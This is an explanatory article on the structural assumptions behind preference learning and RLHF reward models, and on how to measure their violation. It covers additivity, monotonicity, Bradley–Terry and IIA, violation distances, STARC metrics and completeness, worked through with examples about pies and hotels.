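# When the structural assumptions of preference learning are false: measuring the violation and its effect on the learned model

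## What do preference learners assume about preferences?

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from the choices they make. A system shows a person two options, records which one the person picks, and repeats this with other pairs. From these choices it builds a value function, which assigns higher numbers to options the person prefers. Decision analysts have long built value functions by interviewing people. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) describes one with 134 attributes that was used to compare 43 proposed systems for the US Air Force. Chatbot developers now fit value functions, which they call reward models, to annotators' comparisons of two responses, then tune the language model towards responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

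Nobody can compare every pair of options, so the learner uses structural assumptions to infer the remaining preferences. A structural assumption is a restriction on the form of the value function or the choice probabilities that the designer adopts before seeing any data. A common one is that each attribute of an option contributes to its value separately. Another is that more of a good attribute never makes an option worse. When such an assumption is false of a person, none of the models the learner can represent is correct for that person. Statisticians call this misspecification. The learner still returns a function, which may show no sign of the problem.

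### Learning a value function from comparisons

The learner describes each option by its attributes, such as a flat's rent, size and distance from work, or a dish's ingredients and cooking method. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) uses the dish example to explain that someone who prefers one dish to another also reveals something about their taste in ingredients, which the learner can apply to dishes the person has never judged.

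To connect values with answers, the learner needs a rule that tolerates inconsistency, because the same person may answer the same question differently on Monday and on Tuesday. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability of choosing option a over option b as

P(a over b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here u is the value function and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in value into a probability. Two options of equal value are each chosen half the time. The better option is chosen 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. Adding the same constant to every value doesn't change these probabilities. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The formula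 is still the basis of the most common objective for training reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The learner uses maximum likelihood to choose u from the functions its assumptions permit, which may be weighted sums of a few attributes or large neural networks. It looks for the function that makes the recorded answers most probable by minimising the sum of −log σ(u(winner) − u(loser)) over all comparisons.

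### Assumptions about the value function

Every value function assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that a person who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. A tenant might violate this by choosing the larger of two flats unless the rents differ by $100 or more, and then choosing the cheaper one. Flat A has 30 square metres for $900, flat B has 40 for $950, and flat C has 50 for $1,000. The tenant prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C, and no assignment of numbers to the flats can reproduce that cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise says that cycles in human preferences arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, report that a finite set of options always has a value function if the person can compare any two options and does so transitively. That function is not unique,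 since any increasing transformation of it represents the same ranking.

Monotonicity means that raising a desirable attribute, all else equal, never lowers an option's value. Floor space at a fixed rent is a safe example. Sugar in coffee is a counterexample, since most people would like their coffee less with a sixth spoonful. Where monotonicity holds, a learner can settle some comparisons without asking a question. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example, a consultant wants to rent an office, and one office is the same size as another but cheaper, closer to home and to clients, and better equipped, so the consultant can rule out the other.

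Preferential independence holds when the ranking of options that differ only in some attributes does not depend on the fixed levels of the others. A commuter who prefers the shorter journey whatever the rent satisfies it for journey time. Gourmets who want red wine with beef and white wine with fish violate it, because their ranking of wines depends on the dish. So do people who like variety and would rather have steak tomorrow if they eat pizza today, but pizza tomorrow if they eat steak today. Many decision analysts, as Bouyssou and Pirlot note, blame such failures on a poor choice of attributes. On this view, treating variety as an attribute may remove the difficulty. That seems right, but it means that independence is always relative to a description of the options, and whoever writes the description has to foresee the interaction.

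An additive value function is a sum with one term per attribute and no interaction between attributes:

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ).

Additivity is a different restriction from monotonicity. The terms of an additive function can have any shape, so one for sugar can rise and then fall. The product of two positive attributes increases with each attribute but is not additive.

Every additive function satisfies preferential independence, but independence alone does not guarantee that an additive value function exists. By a theorem that Bouyssou and Pirlot set out, one exists if at least three attributes matter to the person, independence holds for every subset of attributes (so that trade-offs between rent and size, for instance, do not depend on location), and two technical conditions are met. Solvability requires that if one level of an attribute makes an option better than some alternative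 and another level makes it worse, a level in between makes the two exactly equal. The Archimedean condition rules out differences in value so large that no number of smaller steps adds up to them.

With only two attributes, independence is much weaker, because it constrains each attribute alone and not the trade-off between them. For values to be a sum of one term per attribute, preferences must also satisfy the Thomsen condition. Writing ~ for indifference, it states that if (x₁, x₂) ~ (y₁, y₂) and (y₁, z₂) ~ (z₁, x₂), then (x₁, z₂) ~ (z₁, y₂). Suppose a man values a wardrobe at the number of jackets plus the number of pairs of trousers plus the number of complete suits they make. He prefers more of either garment however many he has of the other, so preferential independence holds. He is indifferent between five jackets with one pair of trousers and three jackets with two pairs (both worth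 7), and between three jackets alone and one jacket with one pair of trousers (both worth 3). If his values were a sum of a jackets term and a trousers term, he would also have to be indifferent between five jackets alone and one jacket with two pairs of trousers, but the first is worth 5 and the second 4.

Solvability commonly fails when attributes have only a few levels, and then independence does not guarantee additivity, even with the Thomsen condition. Bouyssou and Pirlot construct a ranking of nine options, from two attributes with three levels each, that has no ties and satisfies independence. But four of its comparisons, written as inequalities between sums, add up to a contradiction. Preferences over a finite set of options are additive if and only if a system of linear inequalities, one per preference, has a solution.

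These theorems are about rankings, which don't determine the scale of value. Smith and Dyer give the example of a person who values outcomes by the product of quality of life, the square root of the years lived and a term for consumption. The logarithm of this product is a sum and ranks outcomes the same way, so preferential independence holds. If an analyst asks which quality of life is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally answer 0.6. But on the logarithmic scale, where the function is additive, the halfway point is 0.447, so an additive function built from the natural answers can rank options wrongly. To justify the ordinary method of questioning, Smith and Dyer also require difference independence, which means that a change in one attribute gives an improvement of the same size whatever the levels of the others.

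The Bradley–Terry model has the same complication, because its choice probabilities depend on the size of value differences as well as their sign. If this person's choices follow the formula with u equal to the product, a learner that requires u to be a sum is misspecified, even though some additive function ranks the options the same way.

Ranking lotteries with an additive model requires an even stronger condition. A value function that also ranks lotteries, by their expected value, is a utility function. It is a sum over attributes if and only if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that give each attribute, taken by itself, the same probabilities. This condition is called additive independence. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) illustrates its failure with an agent who assigns 5 to having both health and wealth, 2 to health alone, 1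 to wealth alone and 0 to neither. A lottery that makes all four outcomes equally likely has an expected utility of 2, while a coin toss between both and neither has 2.5. Both lotteries give a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth, yet the agent prefers the coin toss because health is worth more in combination with wealth. When outcomes are certain, a sum that gives 2 points for health and 1 for wealth still reproduces the agent's ranking.

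### Why designers accept such strong assumptions

Ten attributes with five levels each describe 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 options, and an unrestricted value function needs a number for every one of them. An additive function has 41 free numbers: four for each attribute, since one level can serve as the zero, and one for the overall baseline. Comparisons do not even determine the baseline, which leaves 40 numbers to learn. (A model that adds an interaction for every pair of attributes has 761.)

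An additive function also suits people's limited attention. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007) observe in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* that people have difficulty weighing more than five or six attributes at once, and an additive function lets the analyst ask mostly about one attribute at a time. The drawback is that each term affects many options. In the ten-attribute example, the term for one level of one attribute is part of the value of 1,953,125 options, nearly all of which the person will never see.

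### Assumptions about how people choose

The Bradley–Terry formula is also an assumption, but of a different type from additivity or monotonicity. It is part of the behavioural model, the learner's assumption about how a person's preferences produce their observed actions. A person's choices can fit the formula or depart from it whether their value function is additive or contains interactions.

One of the derivations that Hamilton and colleagues collect shows most clearly how much the formula assumes. Choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model for some u exactly when the odds of choosing a over c always equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. Under the model, someone who picks a over b at odds of three to one, and b over c at two to one, must therefore pick a over c at six to one. Real odds of four to one would contradict the model even though the ranking would be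 the same. Benavoli and Azzimonti mention other departures that random noise of this form does not cover, such as an inability to tell apart options of nearly equal value, or several conflicting value functions in one person. Pooling answers from people who disagree raises a similar difficulty, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the different types of annotator who made them.

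When people choose from more than two options, the standard extension of the model makes the probability of each option proportional to e^u. This implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the relative odds of choosing a over b do not change when other options are added or removed. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with three guesses at a person's favourite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half the population loves dogs and half loves cats, choices between "dog" and "cat" split evenly. When "feline", a synonym for "cat", is added, IIA with equal values implies that each option gets a third of the choices, although the dog lovers have no reason to change their answer. A sensible prediction is one half for "dog" and one quarter for each of the others. Xu and colleagues argue that preferences over text violate IIA in general,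 since any message has near-duplicates, and that RLHF algorithms assume it anyway.

Response monotonicity is a property of the learner, unlike the properties above, including the similarly named monotonicity of values. It holds when being told that a is preferred to b raises a's score and lowers b's. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, show that it fails easily. Suppose option a has attributes (1, 0), option b has attributes (2, 0), and the score is a weighted sum of the two attributes. A report that a beats b lowers the weight on the first attribute. If that weight falls from 0 to −0.5, b's score falls to −1, but a's also falls, to −0.5. The score of an option with attributes (0, 1) doesn't change, so that option overtakes a.

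Fageot and colleagues regard this as a defect, and a user who has just praised a may well agree. But if the first attribute is price, the learner has reasonably concluded that cheaper is better. The same result can occur even when the person's values are monotone and additive and the model is correctly specified. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee for a broad class of learners under mild conditions: slightly increasing the weight on a comparison never lowers the preferred option's score relative to the other option's. The guarantee doesn't cover individual scores, and in the paper's experiments with six Llama language models, the chosen response's score sometimes fell. A Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for every option and a standard penalty on large scores does have response monotonicity, but it learns nothing about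 options outside the data.

### Noise, too little data and misspecification

A learned value function can mispredict a person for reasons that call for different remedies. One reason is random noise in the person's answers. Suppose a diner values beef with red wine and fish with white wine at 2 each, values the two mismatched meals at 0, and answers exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula prescribes. Offered a matched and a mismatched meal, this diner picks the mismatched one 12% of the time. Even a learner with the exact value function would mispredict those answers, though it would correctly predict how often they occur.

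Having too little data is a separate problem. After five questions, a couple of stray answers can make the diner seem to prefer mismatched meals. The maximum-likelihood estimate may also not exist in a small sample. If an option has its own score and has won all its comparisons, the likelihood keeps rising as that score goes to infinity. More answers fix both problems and stabilize the estimates.

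More data does not correct the error caused by misspecification. An additive learner has one term for the dish and one for the wine, so any bonus for red wine that improves its predictions about beef worsens those about fish. If the questions cover all pairs of the four meals equally often, the best additive fit gives every meal the same value. However many answers it gets, the learner predicts an even split where the diner picks the matched meal 88% of the time. A different selection of questions changes the fit but does not remove the error. If the questions include only red-wine meals, the learner reproduces the data perfectly by placing beef 2 points above fish. It then predicts that the diner will choose beef over fish with white wine 88% of the time, when the true figure is 12%.

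The diner's values are an extreme case because the preference lies entirely in the interaction. Most people's values are presumably closer to a sum. A learner that assumes a sum may then do little harm, or it may go wrong on exactly the options that matter. Any structural assumption that is not strictly true therefore raises the questions of how false it is and how much this harms the learned model.

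## How can the degree of violation be defined as a distance?

A test of additivity is pass or fail. Someone whose preferences for different attributes interact only slightly fails it, and so does the diner who cares only about matching the wine to the dish. Distinguishing these two people requires measuring how far each is from additivity. *Modeling User Preferences via Theory Refinement* (Geisler, Ha and Haddawy) takes a step in this direction by encoding preferential independence and monotonicity in a neural network and quantifying how far users' preferences violate them.

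A general way to grade a failure is to ask how far the person's values lie from the nearest values that would satisfy the assumption. Let v be the true value function and F the set of all functions that satisfy the assumption. The violation distance is

d(v, F) = inf over f in F of ‖v − f‖.

Here ‖v − f‖ is a single number that summarises the gaps between v and f across all the options. The infimum, inf, is the smallest such number that members of F can reach or approach. A member of F that reaches it is a projection of v. The definition uses only the person's values and the assumption, without data, a learner or noise. The analyst still has to choose the norm ‖·‖, the weight of each option and the unit of measurement, and these choices can change the distance considerably.

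### A two-attribute example

Take a diner who can have apple pie plain, with ice cream, with custard or with both. Let x₁ be 1 if the pie comes with ice cream and 0 if it doesn't, let x₂ do the same for custard, and suppose the diner's values are

v = x₁ + x₂ + γx₁x₂.

Plain pie is worth 0, pie with one topping is worth 1 and pie with both is worth 2 + γ. The number γ is the interaction between the toppings, and v is additive only when γ = 0. At γ = −1.5 the two toppings are too rich together, and the pie with both is worth 0.5, less than a pie with one topping but more than a plain one.

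The distance from v to the nearest additive function is |γ|/4, whether it is measured by the largest gap among the four pies or by the root-mean-square gap with the pies weighted equally. The value of the plain pie plus that of the pie with both toppings, minus the values of the two single-topping pies, is γ for v and 0 for every additive function. The gaps between v and an additive function, taken with the same signs, must therefore add up to γ. The largest gap and the sum of the squared gaps are both smallest when all four gaps have the same size, |γ|/4. At γ = −1.5 the distance is 0.375. The projection values the plain pie at 0.375, each single-topping pie at 0.625 and the pie with both toppings at 0.875, so its top-ranked pie is the diner's third.

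Monotonicity here means that adding a topping never lowers the value. The diner's values satisfy this only when γ is at least −1. At γ = −1.5, the pie with both toppings is worth 0.5 less than either single-topping pie. Raising the value of the two-topping pie by 0.25 and lowering the value of each single-topping pie by 0.25 gives a monotone function, and no monotone function stays within a smaller maximum distance of the diner's values. Under the root-mean-square norm, the closest monotone function instead gives all three pies with toppings their average value, 0.833, at a distance of about 0.204.

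| Distance at γ = −1.5 | To the additive functions | To the monotone functions |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Root-mean-square gap | 0.375 | 0.204 |
| Share of options changed | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Share of pairs misranked | 1/3 | 1/3 |

By the size of the gaps, additivity is the more badly violated assumption. By either of the shares, the two assumptions are equally false.

### The norm

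The largest gap is the strictest of these measures because a small value guarantees that f is close to v on every option, whereas a small root-mean-square gap guarantees closeness only on average. Suppose f matches v exactly on 9,999 of 10,000 options and misses the last by 10. The largest gap is then 10, and the root-mean-square gap is 0.1. The second number is probably more informative for a recommender that shows random options, but it could be badly misleading for a system that searches for the highest-scoring option, because the search may find the option where f is wrong.

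The share of options changed is the smallest fraction of options whose values must change for the assumption to hold. It suits a person with a few isolated exceptions to an otherwise regular pattern, but it ignores the size of the exceptions. In the pie example, changing the value of any one pie restores additivity, so the distance is one in four whether γ is −1.5 or 0.001.

The norm also affects whether the projection is unique. Under the root-mean-square norm, with positive weight on every option, v has exactly one nearest additive function and one nearest monotone function. Under the largest-gap norm, v can have many nearest monotone functions. At γ = −1.5, each of them assigns 0.75 to the three pies with toppings, but the value of the plain pie can be anything from −0.25 to 0.25.

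### The weight of each option

The root-mean-square distance above counts the four pies equally. With weights w₁ to w₄ that add up to 1, the distance to the additive functions becomes

|γ| / √(1/w₁ + 1/w₂ + 1/w₃ + 1/w₄).

Equal weights give |γ|/4 again, and any other weights give less. Suppose 1% of the pies a café sells have both toppings and each of the other three kinds makes up 33%. At γ = −1.5, the distance falls from 0.375 to 0.144, although the diner's values are the same. The projection now fits the three common pies to within 0.05 but assigns 1.875 to the pie with both toppings, whose true value is 0.5. If the café never sells that pie, the distance is zero.

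A violation distance is therefore relative to a population of options, which the analyst has often chosen. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about laboratory experiments, where researchers decide which lotteries or games to show subjects, and a different selection gives the same theory a different score. Fudenberg and colleagues would prefer to use the most economically relevant distribution but concede that it may be unknown. In preference learning, there are at least two natural choices of population, the options in the training data and the options the learned model will later judge. A small distance on the first is poor evidence of a small distance on the second.

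### The unit of measurement

Multiplying v by ten multiplies its distance to the additive functions by ten, so a distance of 0.375 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of v. Dividing by the range of v, the difference between its highest and lowest values, removes this dependence and distinguishes cases that have the same raw distance. For the diner who finds two toppings too rich (γ = −1.5), the values run from 0 to 1, so the violation is 37.5% of the range and an additive function misses much of what matters. For the diner who especially likes the combination (γ = +1.5), the pie with both toppings is worth 3.5, so the same raw distance is only about 11% of the range and an additive function captures most of the diner's preferences.

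The raw distance already has a meaningful unit under the Bradley–Terry model, where a difference in value is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other. At γ = −1.5, the diner chooses a single topping over both 62% of the time, while the projection implies 44%. If the diner answered at random more often, v would be smaller in these units, and so would the distance.

### Cardinal and ordinal violations

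All the measures so far except the share of misranked pairs are cardinal, meaning they treat the numbers v assigns, and not only their order, as facts about the person. On an ordinal reading, only the order is a fact about the person, so any increasing transformation of v describes the same preferences.

The readings disagree about products of positive attributes, like the one in Smith and Dyer's example, which violate additivity on the cardinal reading and nothing on the ordinal one. The pie example contains this case, because

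1 + γv = (1 + γx₁)(1 + γx₂).

When γ = 1, the quantity 1 + v is a product, so its logarithm is a sum of one term for ice cream and one for custard. This additive function ranks the four pies as the diner does, even though the cardinal distance from v to the additive functions is 0.25. A similar transformation exists for every γ above −1, since plain pie then comes last and pie with both toppings comes first. As γ falls from 0 toward −1, the cardinal distance rises steadily from 0 toward 0.25 while the ranking stays the same. At γ = −1 the second topping adds nothing, and below −1 it makes the pie worse. The diner then wants ice cream on plain pie but not on pie with custard, which breaks preferential independence.

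An ordinal distance can be defined as the smallest cardinal distance over all increasing transformations of v, provided the scale is fixed, for instance by giving the worst pie 0 and the best pie 1. Without a fixed scale the definition fails, because dividing v by a million is an increasing transformation and brings any function very close to a constant, which is additive. With the scale fixed this way and γ between −2 and −1, the pie with both toppings gets a value t between 0 and 1, and the distance to the additive functions is (2 − t)/4, which is never below 0.25. The ordinal distance is 0 for every γ above −1 and jumps to 0.25 at −1, while the cardinal distance passes smoothly through 0.25 at the same point.

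The appropriate reading depends on how the model will be used. The ordinal reading is enough to predict which of several certain options a person would pick, but not to predict choices between lotteries or choice probabilities. *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (Ha and Haddawy, 1998) gives an example in which two people assign utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 1, 3, 4 to the same three outcomes. They rank the outcomes identically, but for one in nine randomly drawn pairs of lotteries over these outcomes, they disagree about which lottery is better. A learner that replaced one person's utilities with the other's would therefore make no mistakes about the outcomes themselves but many about lotteries.

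### Distances between rankings

Measuring an ordinal violation requires a distance between preference orders. Ha and Haddawy compare three such distances. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each option moves between the two rankings and halves the total. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared moves. Their "probabilistic distance" is the chance that the two rankings order a random pair of options differently, which the table above lists as the share of pairs misranked.

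These distances can differ on who is closest to whom. Ha and Haddawy imagine three people choosing a night out. Xaviera likes the blues pub best, then a film, then basketball. Yvette puts basketball first, the pub second and the film last. Zelda's order is the exact reverse of Xaviera's. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the footrule puts both Yvette and Zelda at a distance of 1 from Xaviera. Yvette is closer under the Euclidean distance (0.87) and the probabilistic distance (0.67), while Zelda remains at 1 under both. Ha and Haddawy leave open which distance their system should use. They note that the probabilistic distance depends only on the rankings, and object that the footrule and the Euclidean distance also depend on numbering the places 1, 2, 3, when any other increasing sequence would represent the rankings equally well.

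In the pie example at γ = −1.5, an additive function must misrank at least two of the six pairs. If ice cream improves plain pie, additivity implies that it also improves pie with custard, and the same holds with the toppings exchanged. Like the rescaled distance, this measure has a jump. It rises from 0 to one third at γ = −1 and stays there down to γ = −2. It depends on whether a preference has reversed, but not on how strong that preference is.

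A count of misordered pairs also ignores where in the ranking the mistakes occur, although a mistake near the top causes wrong choices from more menus than one near the bottom. Nishimura and Ok (2022), in *A Class of Dissimilarity Semimetrics for Preference Relations*, argue that a distance for economic use should be based on what preferences imply for choice. The most important member of the class they propose, the top-difference semimetric, compares the best options under the two preferences in every possible menu. The additive ranking that misorders only two pairs of pies puts the pie with both toppings first, and it picks a wrong pie from six of the eleven menus with at least two pies.

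The idea of a nearest function also applies to rankings. A person may be unable to compare some options, which leaves their ranking incomplete. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) uses the top-difference semimetric to find the nearest complete preference. On a finite set of options one always exists, but again several may be equally near.

### STARC metrics

Reinforcement learning needs a distance for a harder case, in which a system makes a long series of decisions. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function ranks policies by their expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the raw distance between two reward functions doesn't reliably show whether they rank policies alike. A reward function R and its multiple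 cR rank policies identically for any positive c, but the distance between them can be made arbitrarily large by increasing c. Similarly, εR and −εR can be arbitrarily close if ε is small, even though they rank policies in opposite orders (unless R is indifferent between all policies). With the pie values at γ = −1.5, v and 10v differ by up to 9, while 0.01v and −0.01v never differ by more than 0.02.

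Like scaling, potential shaping changes a reward function without changing how it ranks policies. It assigns a number to each state, then adds to each step's reward the discounted number of the state the system enters minus the number of the state it leaves. Over a series of steps, these amounts cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. A third change shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

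STARC metrics (the name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison) remove these differences before they measure anything. The first step, canonicalisation, replaces each reward function with a standard representative of all the functions that differ from it only by potential shaping and by shifts between outcomes. The second step divides the representative by its norm, which removes the scale. The last step measures the distance between the results. In the version that Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use for their theorems about wrong behavioural models, the representative is the function with the smallest Euclidean norm, and the distance is

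d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖₂,

where s(R) is the representative of R scaled to length 1. If the representative is zero, as it is for a constant reward, s(R) is zero too. The distance runs from 0, for identical rankings of policies, to 1, for opposite ones.

The pie example has one state and four actions, so a policy is a lottery over pies, and canonicalisation amounts to subtracting the average value. At γ = +1.5, the STARC distance from v to the nearest additive function is 0.15. At γ = −1.5, the nearest additive function is a constant, at 0.5, so by this standard no additive function describes the second diner better than indifference between all pies. The projection found earlier is the nearest additive function that isn't constant, at 0.54. The distance is still cardinal. At γ = 1 it is about 0.12, even though the preferences over pies are perfectly additive, because v and its additive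 transformation rank some lotteries differently.

The main argument for STARC metrics is a pair of theorems about regret, the true reward lost by following the wrong reward function. Suppose R₁ is the true reward function and a system switches from one policy to another that scores at least as high under R₂. Skalse and colleagues prove that the switch loses at most a constant times the distance between R₁ and R₂, with the loss measured under R₁ as a fraction of the range of R₁ over all policies. They also prove that some such switch loses at least a second constant times the distance. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC metrics up to constant factors. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and the constants depend on the environment, so the same distance may allow more regret in one environment than in another.

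Skalse and colleagues also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Their STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret. Two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD, which remove potential shaping but not shifts between outcomes, had correlations of 0.778 and 0.782. Replacing the Euclidean norm with the sum of absolute values raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, and one combination of norms lowered EPIC's to 0.052. In a continuous simulation of a robot arm, the distance had to be estimated from samples. The estimate was about 0.9 for two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance was 0, and 1.7 for a reward function and its negative. The estimates put the test functions in the expected order, but their sizes were unreliable.

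### Completeness and restrictiveness

Economists arrived at a similar measure from a different problem, which is how to judge a theory when people's behaviour is partly random. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues call their measure completeness. It compares the theory's prediction error with that of a naive rule and with the lowest error that any rule could achieve with the same information:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

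For squared errors, completeness equals 1 − d(F, f\*)/d(naive, f\*), where f\* is the true average response, F is the set of predictions the theory allows and d is the mean squared distance. Completeness is therefore 1 minus a normalised squared violation distance. If the naive rule predicts the overall average, completeness is R², the share of variance explained. In the pie example, the additive functions are 18% complete at γ = −1.5 and 92% complete at γ = +1.5. The monotone functions are 76% complete at γ = −1.5.

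Subtracting the lowest possible error makes a large difference in practice. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, analysed 8,906 answers to questions about what sure amount of money would be as good as a given lottery. The naive rule, which predicts the lottery's expected value, had a mean squared error of 98.32. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and value money nonlinearly, had an error of 63.75. The lowest achievable error was 61.87, because different people gave different answers to the same question. The theory cut the naive rule's error by only about a third, but it is 95% complete because that was nearly all of the possible reduction.

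A theory can also achieve high completeness by allowing almost anything. To detect this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang fitted the theory to randomly generated answers, requiring only that prices stay between the two prizes and that a better lottery never get a lower price. They define the theory's restrictiveness as its average error after fitting, relative to the naive rule's. Prospect theory's restrictiveness was only 0.29, so it also fits most random answers well. A two-parameter version that drops the curvature of money's value was 91% complete, with a restrictiveness of 0.49. They consider it better than a version that keeps the curvature but drops one of the two probability parameters, because that version is both less complete (84%) and less restrictive (0.43). Expected utility theory, whose only parameter is the curvature, was highly restrictive (0.81) but only 18% complete.

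In the published version, Fudenberg and colleagues compute restrictiveness by dividing the theory's average distance by the naive rule's average distance, instead of averaging the ratios. They contrast it with Selten's older measure, the fraction of possible data sets that a theory fits exactly. Their example has two outcomes, each between 0 and 1. One model requires the second outcome to be higher than the first, and another permits every other square of a fine grid. Each model fits half of all data sets exactly, but every data set is close to one that the grid model permits. Restrictiveness is about 0.30 for the ordering model and about 0.02 for the grid model.

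Restrictiveness is also easy to calculate for additivity. If the values of the four pies are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, they are additive with probability zero, so additivity is maximally strict by Selten's measure. But their average squared distance to the nearest additive function is only 1/48, or 0.021, compared with 1/12 to a constant value of one half. Restrictiveness is the ratio of these distances, 0.25. The diner with γ = −1.5, whose values also run from 0 to 1, has a squared distance of 0.141, nearly seven times the random average. With n two-level attributes, the restrictiveness of additivity is 1 − (n + 1)/2ⁿ, which is 0.5 for three attributes and 0.99 for ten. A good additive fit is therefore much more informative about a person who has judged all 1,024 combinations of ten toppings than about one who has judged only four pies.

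Restrictiveness depends on the analyst's choices, just as the violation distance does. Prospect theory's score rose from 0.29 to 0.50 when Fudenberg, Gao and Liang replaced two-outcome lotteries with three-outcome ones. Fudenberg, Gao and You, in *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings*, find that models look more restrictive on a continuum of options than on a finite set, and describe the choice of distance as a substantive modelling decision. *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (2026) gives an extreme case. With a correlation-based distance and an increasingly fine set of invented data, every theory that some data could refute ends up with the maximum score, so the scores no longer distinguish these theories.

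## How is the distance computed when values can be queried?

Suppose an analyst can ask for the exact value of any option. People rarely answer that precisely, but a trusted stand-in might, such as a simulated customer or a trained model. Ten yes/no attributes describe 1,024 options, so the analyst can query them all and calculate the distance exactly. Thirty attributes describe more than a billion options, so the analyst has to estimate the distance from a sample. This estimate takes few queries for additivity but can take very many for monotonicity.

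### Main effects and interactions

A hotel guest likes pools, gyms and saunas but only has time to use two of them. If xᵢ is 1 when the hotel has amenity i and 0 when it doesn't, the guest's values are

v = min(x₁ + x₂ + x₃, 2).

The average value of the eight possible hotels, weighted equally, is 1.375. Hotels with a pool average 1.75 and hotels without one average 1, so the main effect is +0.375 for having a pool and −0.375 for lacking one. The gym and the sauna have the same main effects. Adding the average and the three main effects gives the additive function 0.25 + 0.75(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). The interaction is the difference between the hotels' actual values and this function.

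Statisticians call this procedure functional analysis of variance. It splits v into a sum of an overall average, a main effect for each attribute, and an interaction term for each pair, triple and larger set of attributes. The interaction term for a pair is the pair's joint average minus the overall average and the two main effects. The term for a larger set is its joint average minus the overall average and the terms for all its smaller subsets.

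For yes/no attributes, Fourier analysis gives the same split in a compact form. Code each attribute as +1 or −1, and let χ_S(x) be the product of the codes of the attributes in a set S. The coefficient v̂(S) is the average of v(x)χ_S(x) over all options. Lange and Vasilyan (2023), in *Agnostic proper learning of monotone functions*, state the two standard identities, which here become

v(x) = Σ v̂(S) χ_S(x) and average of v² = Σ v̂(S)²,

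where both sums run over all sets of attributes. A function is additive exactly when its coefficients are zero for every set of two or more attributes. Subtracting an additive function f from v can therefore cancel the coefficients of the empty set and the single attributes, but it cannot touch the rest. By the second identity, applied to v − f, the squared root-mean-square distance to the additive functions is

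d² = the sum of v̂(S)² over all sets S with at least two attributes.

For the hotel guest, each main effect has the coefficient 3/8, and each interaction (three pairs and one triple) has −1/8. The squared main-effect coefficients sum to 27/64 and the squared interaction coefficients to 4/64, so interactions account for 4/31 of the variance, about 13%, and the distance is √(4/64) = 0.25. The projection is exact for hotels with one amenity and 0.25 too low for hotels with two. For the hotel with all three, it gives 2.5 instead of 2 because it adds 0.75 for the third amenity, which adds nothing for the guest.

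When there are too many options to query them all, the analyst can estimate the same quantities from a random sample. An additive function of n yes/no attributes has only n + 1 coefficients, and each is an average. The analyst fits the coefficients on one part of the sample and measures the squared gaps on the other, since the gaps on the options used for fitting would look too small. If the values lie in a fixed range, the number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to n.

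### The four-point test

An analyst who only wants to know whether two attributes interact can compare four options. With all other attributes fixed, the test for a pool and a gym calculates

Δ = v(both) − v(pool only) − v(gym only) + v(neither).

If v is additive, Δ is always zero, as in the pie example. Conversely, if Δ is zero for every pair of attributes, every choice of their levels and every setting of the other attributes, then v is additive. Checking whether Δ is zero is therefore a numerical test of the difference independence that Smith and Dyer require.

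Δ can depend on the setting of the other attributes. The guest's values give Δ = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 in hotels without a sauna and Δ = 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1 in hotels with one. An analyst who asked only about hotels without a sauna would wrongly conclude that the pool and the gym do not interact, so it is safer to choose the setting at random.

The test also shows that the distance in the largest-gap norm is at least |Δ|/4, as with the pies. For the guest, this lower bound is 0.25 and the true distance is 1/3. To estimate the root-mean-square distance d, the analyst can average Δ² over random settings for each pair of attributes, add up the averages and divide by 16. The result equals d² if attributes interact only in pairs. Otherwise it is too high, because it counts each three-way interaction three times, each four-way interaction six times, and so on. For the guest it is 0.094, while d² is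 0.0625.

### Correlated attributes

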